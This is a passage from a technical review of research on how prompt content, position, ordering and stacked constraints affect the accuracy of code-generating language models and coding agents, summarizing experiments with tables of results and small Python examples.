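In these results, added text helps when it supplies something that the task requires and the model does not have, such as the access rule, the description of a withheld file or the Java declarations. A summary of a file that the agent can open does not do this, nor does a warning about slow tests when the agent's problem is a bug in its own code. Such text can still cost money, mislead the model or add to the long sessions in which programmers report context rot.

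A larger experiment supports the criterion with newer models. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked agents to extend projects whose existing code followed one convention when the developer wanted another, such as returning identifiers as strings instead of numbers. Without guidance, none of 120 attempts across four open-source projects both passed the tests and used the preferred convention. With a written rule in the instruction file, 117 did. Agents cannot tell from existing code that a team wants to change its convention.

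*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* reports a case in which a description helped an agent even though it only restated code the agent could have requested. The agent received an issue report about `lambdify`, a file of 1,402 lines, and named the functions it wanted to see. It then received only their code and returned replacements. Without a description of the file, each of its three attempts failed one test. With the description, all three succeeded and used fewer tokens than loading the whole file would have taken. Across all the files in this experiment, agents succeeded in 17 of 33 runs with a description and 14 without, so `lambdify` accounts for the entire difference.

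This fits the criterion if "missing" means missing from what the agent has read. The agent had seen only the functions it asked for, and the description may have revealed a connection to another function that it had no reason to request. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not identify which part of the description made the difference.

The criterion that added text helps only when it supplies something missing becomes true by definition, and predicts nothing, if any text that helps is assumed to have done so. To make it testable, an experimenter could record what the agent read before it began to write, then add text that repeats only those parts. The criterion predicts no gain, so a gain would count against it. A gain is plausible because the repeated text may put the information closer to the request.

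## Position, order and distance from the request

Repeating a fact next to the request can help only if a model's use of text depends on where that text is in the prompt. Gu and colleagues suggested that this dependence might explain the tasks lost with their API-first prompts. Experimenters test for it by moving parts of the prompt, but a single move can change several things at once.

In the prompt below, `invoice_total` has to call `convert`, which calls `latest_rate`. The other two functions are unrelated to the task. Suppose each function is 100 tokens long.

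```python
def latest_rate(source, target):
    return RATES[source, target]

def convert(amount, source, target):
    return amount * latest_rate(source, target)

def parse_log_line(line):
    level, message = line.split(": ", 1)
    return level, message

def page_title(name):
    return name.strip().title()

# Write invoice_total(items, currency). Use convert().
```

Moving `latest_rate` from the top of the prompt to just above the request adds no text and removes none, but it changes four other things:

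| Measure | Meaning | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Tokens from the start of the prompt to the piece | `latest_rate` 0, `convert` 100 | `latest_rate` 300, `convert` 0 |
| Distance | Tokens between the piece and the request | `latest_rate` 300, `convert` 200 | `latest_rate` 0, `convert` 300 |
| Relative order | Which needed piece comes first | `latest_rate` | `convert` |
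| Spread | Tokens from the start of the first needed piece to the end of the last | 200 | 400 |

After the move, `convert` calls a function defined later in the prompt, which is a forward reference. Python runs the program correctly in either order, because both functions exist by the time anything calls `convert`.

Absolute position and distance from the request are especially hard to separate. When the request comes last in a prompt of fixed length, moving a passage further from the start also moves it closer to the request. Separating the two effects requires changing the prompt's length or moving the request. Du and colleagues varied the length, and Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy on code even when the distance stayed fixed.

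### The U-shaped curve

The best-known experiment on position, from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages followed by a general-knowledge question. One passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest search results that did not. Models did best when the passage with the answer came first or last and worst when it was in the middle.

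GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the passage containing the answer. When the prompt had 20 or 30 passages and that one was in the worst position, the model scored below 56.1%, so it must have failed some questions that it could answer from memory. These prompts were only a few thousand tokens long, since each passage had at most 100 tokens.

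Liu and colleagues also tried putting the question both before and after the material. In a lookup task with 300 pairs of random identifiers, the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo found the right value 45.6% of the time when the question came only at the end and the target pair was in the worst position. When the question appeared in both places, it found every value. Repeating the question made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

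In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-14B find entries in a large table. Both did much worse when the request came only at the end than when it came at the beginning or in both places, as one would expect of models that process text from left to right.

The U shape is not universal. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did better the closer the answer was to the end of the prompt, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions showed the U. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes from its review of earlier research that the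 shape depends on the model, the prompt length and the task.

### Following calls through a prompt

Writing code often requires a model to follow one function to another. Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, tested this with small artificial programs. Every prompt ended with an unfinished assertion about a function, and the model had to supply the string that the function returns. Without its padding, a prompt might look like this:

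```python
def qzrt_41882_lomuw():
    return "hbtrwkmyda"

def vaxoe_88213_pyn():
    return qzrt_41882_lomuw()

def rilpb_90731_tzu():
    return vaxoe_88213_pyn()

assert rilpb_90731_tzu() ==
```

This is a three-step task because the model has to follow three functions to reach the string. In the two-step task, the function in the assertion calls the one that returns the string, and in the one-step task it returns the string itself. In the fourth task, concatenation, the function in the assertion calls two others and joins the strings they return.

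The names and strings were random, so the models could not guess the answers from their training. Assogba and Ren also made every answer begin with a quotation mark, because some models had completed the assertion by calling the same function again, which is correct but does not test the model.

The prompts were padded to about 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens with functions from HumanEval and up to five distractor functions built like the real ones. For each set of needed functions, the padding stayed the same while the positions and order of the needed functions changed. The models tested were six open models with 1 to 15.5 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of three answers was right.

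The three-step task was harder than the two-step task, and concatenation was the hardest. At 8,000 tokens, every open model solved fewer than 10% of the concatenation prompts, while GPT-4o solved about 90%. Forward references generally made the tasks harder. The table gives accuracy in percent with five distractor functions in the prompt. A two-step task can have at most one forward reference.

| Task and prompt length | Model | No forward reference | One | Two |
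|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, 4,000 tokens | StarCoderBase-7B | 87.2 | 34.1 | – |
| Two-step, 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o | 96.2 | 83.9 | – |
| Three-step, 4,000 tokens | StarCoderBase-7B | 65.4 | 42.0 | 20.5 |
| Three-step, 4,000 tokens | GPT-4o mini | 53.3 | 67.1 | 62.8 |
| Three-step, 8,000 tokens | GPT-4o | 85.2 | 91.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenation, 4,000 tokens | GPT-4o mini | 64.9 | 52.7 | 45.5 |

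Assogba and Ren highlight drops of 44.9 percentage points for StarCoderBase-7B on the three-step task and 12.3 points for GPT-4o on the two-step task. Their detailed results include a larger drop for StarCoderBase-7B, from 87.2% to 34.1%. The prompts in each comparison contain the same functions, so differences in length or content can't explain the drops.

The three-step results are less consistent. At all three prompt lengths, GPT-4o mini did better with two forward references than with none. This may be because reversing the chain also moves the string closer to the assertion, which may sometimes outweigh the harm from the order. But reversal also moves the string closer in the two-step task, where nearly every model did worse.

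Assogba and Ren suggest that forward references are harder because models learn to look backwards for information. Training data may reinforce this habit. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) describes a code model trained on projects whose files were sorted so that each file came after the files it imports. In such data, a definition usually comes before the code that uses it.

### A limit on distance

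Two of the models, Mistral-7B and StarCoder2-7B, use sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend directly only to the previous 4,096 tokens. Information from further back can reach the answer only through tokens in between. In 8,000-token prompts, both models failed even the one-step task when the function was more than about 4,000 tokens from the assertion. The other models did well wherever the function was.

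This is the clearest evidence of a distance effect, because Assogba and Ren also changed the window in Mistral-7B. With a window of 2,048 tokens, accuracy dropped to zero at a correspondingly shorter distance. With 8,192 tokens, the model no longer failed completely, but it still did worse when the distance between the function and the assertion exceeded about 60% of the prompt's length. Such a model may therefore be unable to copy a string over distances much shorter than its advertised context window.

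### Wrong answers and spread

In the concatenation task, 33.1% of the wrong answers contained only one of the two strings. Across all tasks with distractors, about 20% of the wrong answers were strings returned by distractor functions. Most wrong answers had almost nothing in common with the right string.

The effect of spread varied between models. The performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed as the needed functions moved apart in the two-step task. The three StarCoderBase models got worse, but only when the prompt contained a forward reference. DeepSeekCoder, StarCoder2 and Mistral did well when the functions were very close together or very far apart, and worse in between. The widest spread puts one function near the start of the prompt and the other near the end, so this may be another case of the U-shaped curve.

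To test the effect of spacing, Tian and colleagues gave models programming problems with 32,000 tokens of documentation that included ten relevant entries. They disguised the documentation so that models could not rely on memory. The share of tests passed varied by 20–30% as the ten entries went from adjacent to evenly spaced across the prompt. In two lookup tasks, performance fell sharply at first and then more slowly as the spacing increased.

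Performance on code fluctuated rather than declining steadily, and Tian and colleagues built each task from only 15 to 20 hand-written examples. Spacing the entries evenly also puts some at the beginning, middle and end, so it changes their positions as well as their spread. Larger models coped better with entries grouped in the middle, at least when searching a table, but model size did little to reduce the effect of spacing.

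### Comments that name the callers

Assogba and Ren recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding a comment above each function that listed the functions it calls and the functions that call it. In the currency example, the comment above `latest_rate` would name `convert` as its caller. Code analysis tools can generate these comments without a language model.

Comments covering both a function's callers and the functions it calls raised average accuracy from 46.9% to 76.8% on the three-step task and from 23.3% to 36.4% on concatenation. In the best case, accuracy tripled. Most of the gain on the three-step task came from naming the callers. A bare list of callers raised the average to 72.9%, while a bare list of the functions called raised it only to 47.8%.

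The comments also helped when there were no forward references, raising accuracy on three-step prompts from 48.6% to 73.9%. They probably helped by shortening the chain. The comments in this task listed every function in the chain, so the one above the function that returns the string also contained the name in the assertion. The model could look for that name and copy the string below it without following any calls.

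Real code may benefit less from the comments, because its names usually give clues about what calls what. Assogba and Ren acknowledge that models might do better with realistic names than with random ones. They did not test the comments in a working retrieval system and describe them as exploratory.

### Copying code and predicting what it does

Returning a string is close to copying, which models do well from any position. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared copying with understanding what code does. They hid a short function among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, in prompts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and moved it through eleven positions. The request appeared both before and after the code. In one test the model had to reproduce the function, and in another it had to predict what the function returns for a given input.

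The six strongest models, which included GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, reproduced the function correctly more than 95% of the time wherever it appeared in the prompt. Accuracy at predicting the function's output depended much more on position. On CRUXEval, a standard set of output-prediction questions, the median model lost 53.36% of its best accuracy when the function was in the worst position. Accuracy was lowest when the function was 60–80% of the way through the prompt, rather than in the exact middle.

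Štorek and colleagues suspected that CRUXEval understates the problem, because a model can sometimes guess a function's output from its general appearance. When they removed half the lines from the functions, the models kept roughly 40–55% of their accuracy, even though the remaining code could no longer produce the right answers. They therefore built SemTrace, a test in which each line of a function adds a random number to the input and stores the result in a different place in a list. A model has to use every line and can't rely on familiar patterns.

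On SemTrace, the median loss was 92.73%. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 85.25% of the tasks with no other code in the prompt. With 80 other functions in the prompt, its accuracy was 53 percentage points lower in the worst position than in the best. Codestral and Gemma 3 27B fell to zero, but their losses are less informative because they had solved only 23.25% and 12.25% of the tasks without the added code. JavaScript and PHP versions of the test gave similar results on a smaller set of models.

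GPT-4.1 was the exception, scoring near-perfectly on SemTrace wherever the function was placed. Štorek and colleagues suggest that it had memorized the answers to two-digit sums and so only had to find the numbers. With four-digit sums, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points when the function was in the middle, and with six-digit sums, accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve across positions. Longer sums are also harder, which may make the model more sensitive to position.

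This distinction probably matters for generation too. If `invoice_total` needs only the name and parameters of `convert`, the model mostly has to copy them. If the new function has to handle whatever `convert` returns for an unknown currency, the model has to work out what `convert` does, and its position is more likely to matter. Štorek and colleagues did not test code generation, and none of their models reasons at length before answering.

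### Results that do not form a U

A study of long prompts from February 2026 found the start of the prompt to be the weakest place. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, the researchers put the code needed to answer a question at the start, middle or end of a large body of unrelated Java or COBOL. COBOL is an old business language that appears less often in training data. These are the percentages of correct answers at 128,000 tokens, when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list:

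| Model | Language | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | Java | 52.6 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | COBOL | 40.0 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| Granite-4-8B | Java | 39.5 | 53.5 | 64.0 |
| Granite-4-8B | COBOL | 20.0 | 32.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | Java | 62.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | COBOL | 69.3 | 65.3 | 70.7 |

Granite and Llama did better the later the code appeared, a pattern known as recency bias. Granite also showed this bias with 64,000 tokens of COBOL, answering 7 of 45 questions correctly with the code at the start, 16 with it in the middle and 28 with it at the end. Position hardly affected the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. Position effects in models that answer directly may therefore not carry over to models that reason first, though this is evidence from only one model.

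Irrelevant code also tended to do slightly more harm near the end of the longest prompts. Granite answered 47.4% of the questions correctly when an unrelated snippet came at the start of 128,000 tokens of Java, and 39.5% when it came at the end. A function may therefore have the most effect at the end of a prompt, whether it helps or misleads the model.

Two older studies of debugging found the opposite bias. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters!*, gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek's chat model a failing test and a list of the methods it ran, and asked which method was faulty. On Java projects, the first answer was right 57% of the time when the faulty method headed the list and 20% when it came last. Renaming the methods did not remove the bias. Dividing the list into groups of ten cut the gap between the best and worst order to one point, compared with 22 points for groups of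 fifty.

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, had six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, look for security flaws in whole files. They moved the same faulty lines to different places in the files and found that models tended to miss flaws near the end of large files. Splitting the files into smaller parts of a suitable size raised the share of flaws found by more than 37% on average.

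The five studies of position place the best and worst regions differently:

| Study | What the model had to do | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in the Middle* | Answer a question from one of several passages | Start and end | Middle |
| Štorek and colleagues | Predict the output of a function | Near the start and end | 60–80% of the way through |
| *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* | Answer a question about code | End | Start |
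| Rafi and colleagues | Pick the faulty method from a list | Start | End |
| Sovrano and colleagues | Find a security flaw in a file | Before the end | End |

No single position has proved safe for every task and model. Some of the disagreement may come from the tasks. A model ranking a list of methods may tend to keep the order it received, which would favour the first item. A model searching for a flaw has no particular name to look for, unlike one looking for a given function. The measurements may also contribute, since an experiment with only three positions could miss a weak region 60–80% of the way through the context. In Chroma's tests of 18 models, the position of a planted sentence made no notable difference.

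### Reordering the code given to a model

Few experiments test how the order of retrieved code affects code generation. The most direct was an entry in a 2025 competition run by the software company JetBrains, in which small models filled in missing code. Yusuf, Caumartin and Costa (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, retrieved the most similar files from the project and put the best match at the start of the prompt, then reversed the order so that the best match was closest to the missing code. The score measured how many short runs of characters the completion shared with the original code.

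With three files, the reversal raised the average Python score from 0.62 to 0.64, and the best Kotlin score did not change. But the competition software cut text from the start of any prompt that was too long, so with the original order it could cut the best match. The scores for each model suggest that this truncation mattered. Mellum, whose context window of 8,192 tokens was about half the size of the others', rose from 0.61 to 0.68, while Codestral gained 0.01 and Qwen2.5-Coder lost 0.02. The experiment is therefore better evidence for protecting the best match from truncation than for any effect of distance.

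Other systems already put the most relevant file last. Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, trained a small model on project files selected and arranged in different ways, including at random. In every case, the trained model completed between 46.8% and 48.8% of the lines that use the project's own functions. They always tested it with the most relevant file last, so the results show that the order of the training data mattered little, but not whether order in the prompt matters.

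Evidence on newer models comes from coding agents. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, shuffled the functions, classes and methods inside the files that each SWE-bench Verified task required the agent to change. They kept any order that Python needs to load the file, but a function could end up before or after the functions it calls. The share of tasks solved fell for all three models, though only the drop for GPT-5.4-mini was statistically significant:

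| Model | Original order | Shuffled order | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 43.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 43.4% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 72.0% | 5.0% |

The shuffling was one of four changes Chen and colleagues made to test whether agents rely on memories of well-known projects. On 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, its success rate stayed at 17.27% with all four changes applied. The small losses on SWE-bench Verified may therefore come from an unfamiliar layout rather than a harder order. An agent also chooses which parts of a file to read, so shuffling the file does not determine the order of the code in its prompt. Either way, order inside a file seems to hurt these agents far less than it hurt StarCoderBase-7B.

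### Assembling the prompt

For a tool that builds prompts, these results favour an arrangement that is easy to try. In the currency example, the two irrelevant functions would come first, then `latest_rate`, then `convert`, then the request. This order puts the needed functions as close to the request as possible, places each function before any that call it, and keeps the spread to only 200 tokens. Truncation from the start would remove the irrelevant code first. In a long prompt, the tool could also state the request at both the beginning and the end, which helped with lookups and did little harm elsewhere.

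It is uncertain how much current models benefit from better ordering. The large effects of order were measured on artificial programs and on models from 2024 or earlier, and the newer agents lost at most a few points. A model with sliding-window attention is a special case, because any function it must copy from needs to be within the window.

The same reasoning suggests testing the failures that Gu and colleagues found by moving the API information below the in-file context. This would put it almost next to the request without changing the prompt's length or content. If the lost tasks then passed, distance or order would be the likely cause. But the move would also put the file's calls to those functions before the information about them, and push the file's own code slightly further from the request.

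A second version could leave the API information at the top and repeat it just above the request. The definitions would still come first, though the prompt would be slightly longer. If the model solved the same previously failed tasks with both versions, distance would be the better explanation. No published experiment seems to have made either comparison on those tasks.

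## Tasks that need several pieces of information at once

One possible explanation for the tasks that Gu and colleagues saw fail is that the model could not combine API information with in-file context. Programmers often need facts from several places, so the explanation is tempting, but it does not fit tasks that the model had already solved with API information alone. Suppose that the file where `invoice_total` belongs defines this class:

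```python
class Money:
    def __init__(self, amount, currency):
        self.amount = amount
        self.currency = currency
```

A description of `convert` is enough if the tests expect `invoice_total` to return a plain number, but the model also needs the class if they expect a `Money` object.

| What the tests expect | API information only | In-file context only | Both | Possible reasons for the failure with both |
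|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain number | pass | fail | fail | The surplus material does harm, or chance |
| A `Money` object | fail | fail | fail | The model cannot join the pieces, or cannot use one of them |

Only the `Money` version can produce a failure of composition, in which a model can use each piece of information separately but not together. The tasks Gu and colleagues described match the plain-number version. Some may require calls to three different functions, but the model had already combined the facts about those functions when it passed with API information alone.

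In-file context can still change what the model attempts. Given the class, for example, the model might return a `Money` object when the task calls for a number. Stating the return type would then help more than making the facts easier to combine.

Showing that a model fails at combining the parts of a task requires testing each part separately. For the `Money` version, one request could ask only for a conversion and another only for a `Money` object built from a given number. If the model passes both but fails `invoice_total`, the likely problem is combining them. The interaction calculation cannot show this because it compares scores on whole tasks.

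### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of cases in which a model gets the combined question wrong, out of those in which it gets both steps right. If f is the first step and g the second:

gap = P(g(f(x)) wrong | f(x) right and g(f(x)) right when f(x) is given)

For example, a model may correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and give his birth year as 1971, but give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

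Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often models fail to combine steps they can solve separately. Their 18 tasks combine facts, translation, arithmetic or changes to words. Each prompt gave ten worked examples, and the model had to answer immediately. Depending on the task, a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose steps it could solve.

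On four of the tasks, the gap shrank from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but it did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

These models had to recall facts from training, whereas a code-generating model often finds its facts in the prompt and can write the intermediate steps as code. Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones correctly. These scores include questions where the model lacked one of the facts.

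*Composition Collapse* (2026) is closer to retrieval because its prompts supplied the facts. The models answered every sub-question correctly in only 21.8% of cases, and in 88.9% of those they still got the main question wrong. The questions were about dates and periods, so these figures may not apply to code. The paper also found that the gap between answering the sub-questions and answering the main question looks up to 9.8 percentage points larger when the experimenter does not check that the model knows the underlying facts reliably. This is because a lucky answer to a sub-question makes a later failure look like a failure to combine facts.

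Grading errors can inflate the gap too. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models solved the steps but not the whole in 33–48% of families of mathematics problems. Removing cases with grading or format errors lowered this to 24–37%. In one family, a model solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts, but failed the full problem all eight times when given the answers to both steps. The smaller gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts with the same help.

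*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) asked models to solve a problem and then call their own solution in solving a harder one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 96.2% at pass@1 on the original HumanEval and 76.2% on the extended version. The extended problems may be harder in themselves, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure only the difficulty of building on an earlier solution. *CodeWalk* (2026) joined verified problems into deeper tasks and found that frontier models' scores fell by more than their failures on the separate problems could explain. Training on such tasks raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by up to 34.1 points, so training can reduce at least some of the weakness in small models.

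### Examples of one skill at a time

Relevant, correct context can make a combined task harder when each piece shows only one part of the task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used examples to teach 12 open models invented meanings for two symbols. In one task, a star before two words meant "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them meant "swap them", so the correct answer to `* Rich Humble #` is "Proud Poor".

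The prompts mixed examples of each single skill with examples that combined the skills. Adding combined examples helped, but adding single-skill examples usually lowered accuracy. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples for each skill rose from 2 to 30. As examples of one skill accumulated, the models became more likely to perform only that skill. Liu and colleagues found that the models matched the question to examples mainly by the symbols and often failed to recognize that the question combined two skills. Adding intermediate steps to the examples did not reliably fix this.

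In Assogba and Ren's concatenation task, wrong answers often contained only one of the two required strings. If this pattern carries over to coding, an existing function that calls `convert` and wraps the result in `Money` would be more useful than many separate examples of each. It may not carry over, because the tasks were word puzzles and most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When every requirement must hold

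Programming tasks often have many requirements that must all hold. The simplest model assumes that a program meets each of n requirements with the same probability p, and that success on one has no bearing on the others:

P(all n met) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95 and ten requirements, the result is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The chance of complete success in percent falls quickly for less reliable models:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | 3 requirements | 6 | 10 | 20 |
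|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97 | 94 | 90 | 82 |
| 95% | 86 | 74 | 60 | 36 |
| 90% | 73 | 53 | 35 | 12 |

In this model, adding requirements lowers the chance of success even though the language model handles each one exactly as well as before. A drop in the joint score therefore doesn't by itself show that the requirements interfere with each other.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the calculation on 500 basic Python problems with up to six mutually compatible style rules, on matters such as line length, indentation and variable names. The table gives the percentage of programs that followed every rule, next to p⁶ calculated from the score with one rule.

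| Model | One rule | Three rules | Six rules | Predicted for six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 76 | 68 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96 | 67 | 1 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97 | 79 | 13 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 66 | 12 | 53 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 95 | 79 | 37 | 74 |

The prediction works for GPT-4o but is far off for the other models, because their chance of following a rule changed when other rules were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when there were five others. The rule to include a licence notice may have caused this drop, since licence text has long lines, but the experiment did not test this.

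When Harada and colleagues instead multiplied the success rates they had measured with all six rules present, the prediction was off by only one point on average. This is weak evidence that models like Claude follow each rule independently of the others, because a model that follows one rule 2% of the time can follow all six at most 2% of the time, however the rules are related.

The programs passed their functional tests about as often when more rules were added. The models mostly failed by dropping style rules rather than by solving the problem incorrectly.

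Newer models can handle more instructions, although the evidence comes from writing prose, not code. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 compatible constraints on a short text, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter. The share of texts that met every constraint fell to half or less at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

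Each added constraint lowered the average chance of meeting any single constraint by about 8% of its value, following 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for k constraints. At eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had a 41% chance on every constraint, fewer than one attempt in a thousand would meet all eight. The observed rate is much higher because a few strong models and easy sets of constraints produce most of the complete successes.

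Within each model, failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated (0.067 on average). The stronger correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, since one wrong sentence count can break several at once. Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their work, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two.

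### Where independence fails

Anand and Chattaraj (2026) found more interference in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, which did not screen out incompatible instructions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 20 instructions at once. On HumanEval problems, the share of instructions followed fell from 96% with one instruction to 45% with 20 for Sonnet, from 91% to 44% for GPT-5-mini, and from 84% to 34% for Gemini.

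Some of that loss was unavoidable. Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 are logically impossible to satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". A response to all 22 instructions in the pool could satisfy at most 18, because four separate conflicts each force it to break at least one instruction.

Other pairs of instructions are possible to follow together but still failed far more often than they would if the failures were independent. In tests on requests for advice, Sonnet always produced exactly five bullet points when given only that instruction, and always included a section of assumptions when asked only for that, but it never did both when given both instructions. About 12% of the possible pairs showed significant interference. Many of these instructions govern the layout of an answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model combines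 functions in a program.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested every combination of output format, assigned persona and urgent wording. Instructions that were neutral or even helpful separately could greatly reduce performance when combined. Models in the GPT-4.1 family resisted this effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini improved when it had to follow a fixed format. Adding instructions also made the prompts longer, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from the effect of combining instructions.

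An average p can also mislead when some rules are harder to follow than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects' instruction files against code that agents had committed. Agents complied 59.8% of the time on average, but they followed some instructions every time and others never. With p = 0.6, the formula gives about a 0.6% chance that ten rules all hold. The actual chance would be 100% if agents always followed all ten rules, and zero if there was even one they never followed.

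### Structural constraints on a whole program

Experiments with style rules check whether a model follows instructions, but a requirement about how to build a program can also make the program work less well. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured this in *Constraint decay* on backends, the part of a web application that runs on a server. They presented the paper at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

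Every task used the same API contract, a specification of the 19 operations that a blogging service must provide. In 80 greenfield tasks, coding agents built the service from an empty folder, using one of eight web frameworks in Python or Node.js. The prompt then added up to three structural constraints:

- Architecture: the code must have four layers in separate directories, with dependencies running in only one direction.
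- Database: the service must use either SQLite or PostgreSQL.
- Object-relational mapper: the code must use a named library that represents database records as ordinary objects.

The same 291 checks tested every version of the service through its web interface, so the organization of the code did not affect them. Separate programs checked the structure, and a run that broke a structural constraint scored zero. Agents attempted each task three times. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed for some combinations of agent software and model.

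| Agent and model | Tasks | No constraints | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 16 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 16 | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 16 | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 80 | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |

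The eight combinations that passed more than half of the checks without constraints lost an average of 30 percentage points with all three constraints. The agents rarely ignored the constraints. Removing the penalty for breaking them reduced the average loss only to 28 points, so most of the loss came from the service behaving incorrectly. Harada and colleagues had found the opposite with style rules, where the programs kept working but followed the rules less closely.

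Dente and colleagues compared tasks that differed by just one constraint. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points on average, SQLite by 14.3, the layered architecture by 9.1, and an object-relational mapper by less than two. GPT-5.2 did better when its prompt also named the mapper, perhaps because this specified how to access the data. Part of the decline comes from the extra work of using a database, since an agent without that requirement could keep the data in memory.

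The constraints added only a few paragraphs to a specification of about 500 lines, so the length of the initial prompt is an unlikely cause of the failures. However, the average total input an agent processed per run rose from 1.0 million to 3.1 million tokens, so long sessions may have contributed.

GPT-5.2 classified the failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5 by cause, and its labels agreed with a human's in 49 of 50 checked cases. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved wrongly. Around 45% of those came from database queries that returned wrong results or from misuse of the database libraries. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors came from a default setting in the Fastify framework that rejects certain empty requests. Average scores were about 50% with frameworks that have few hidden conventions, such as Express and Flask, and about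 25% with Django and FastAPI.

Complete success was much rarer than one would expect from the average scores. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of the checks under all three constraints, but only one of its 12 runs passed everything. The 291 checks are closely related, because later requests depend on data created by earlier ones, and a single fault can make many checks fail. If the checks were independent, even one complete success would be practically impossible.

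The 20 feature tasks required agents to work on existing projects instead of starting from scratch. Agents had to restore features that the researchers had removed from projects that already used a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an object-relational mapper. GPT-5.2 restored 50% or 55% of the features on the first attempt, depending on the agent software, and Qwen3-Coder-Next restored fewer than 17%. These tasks have no version without constraints, so they do not measure how much the constraints contributed to the failures.

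The evidence is thinnest for the strongest models. The experiment tested GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.5 only with the simpler agent software and on only 16 of the greenfield tasks, which left 12 runs for each number of constraints. Dente and colleagues compared scores on the smaller set with scores on the full 80 tasks for three other models, and the two correlated closely. But GPT-5-mini's decline was larger on the smaller set, at 40 points instead of 28 with Mini-SWE-Agent and 35 instead of 14 with OpenHands. The smaller set may also overstate the losses of the strongest models, and the experiment included no model newer than early 2026.

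## What added context changes inside the model

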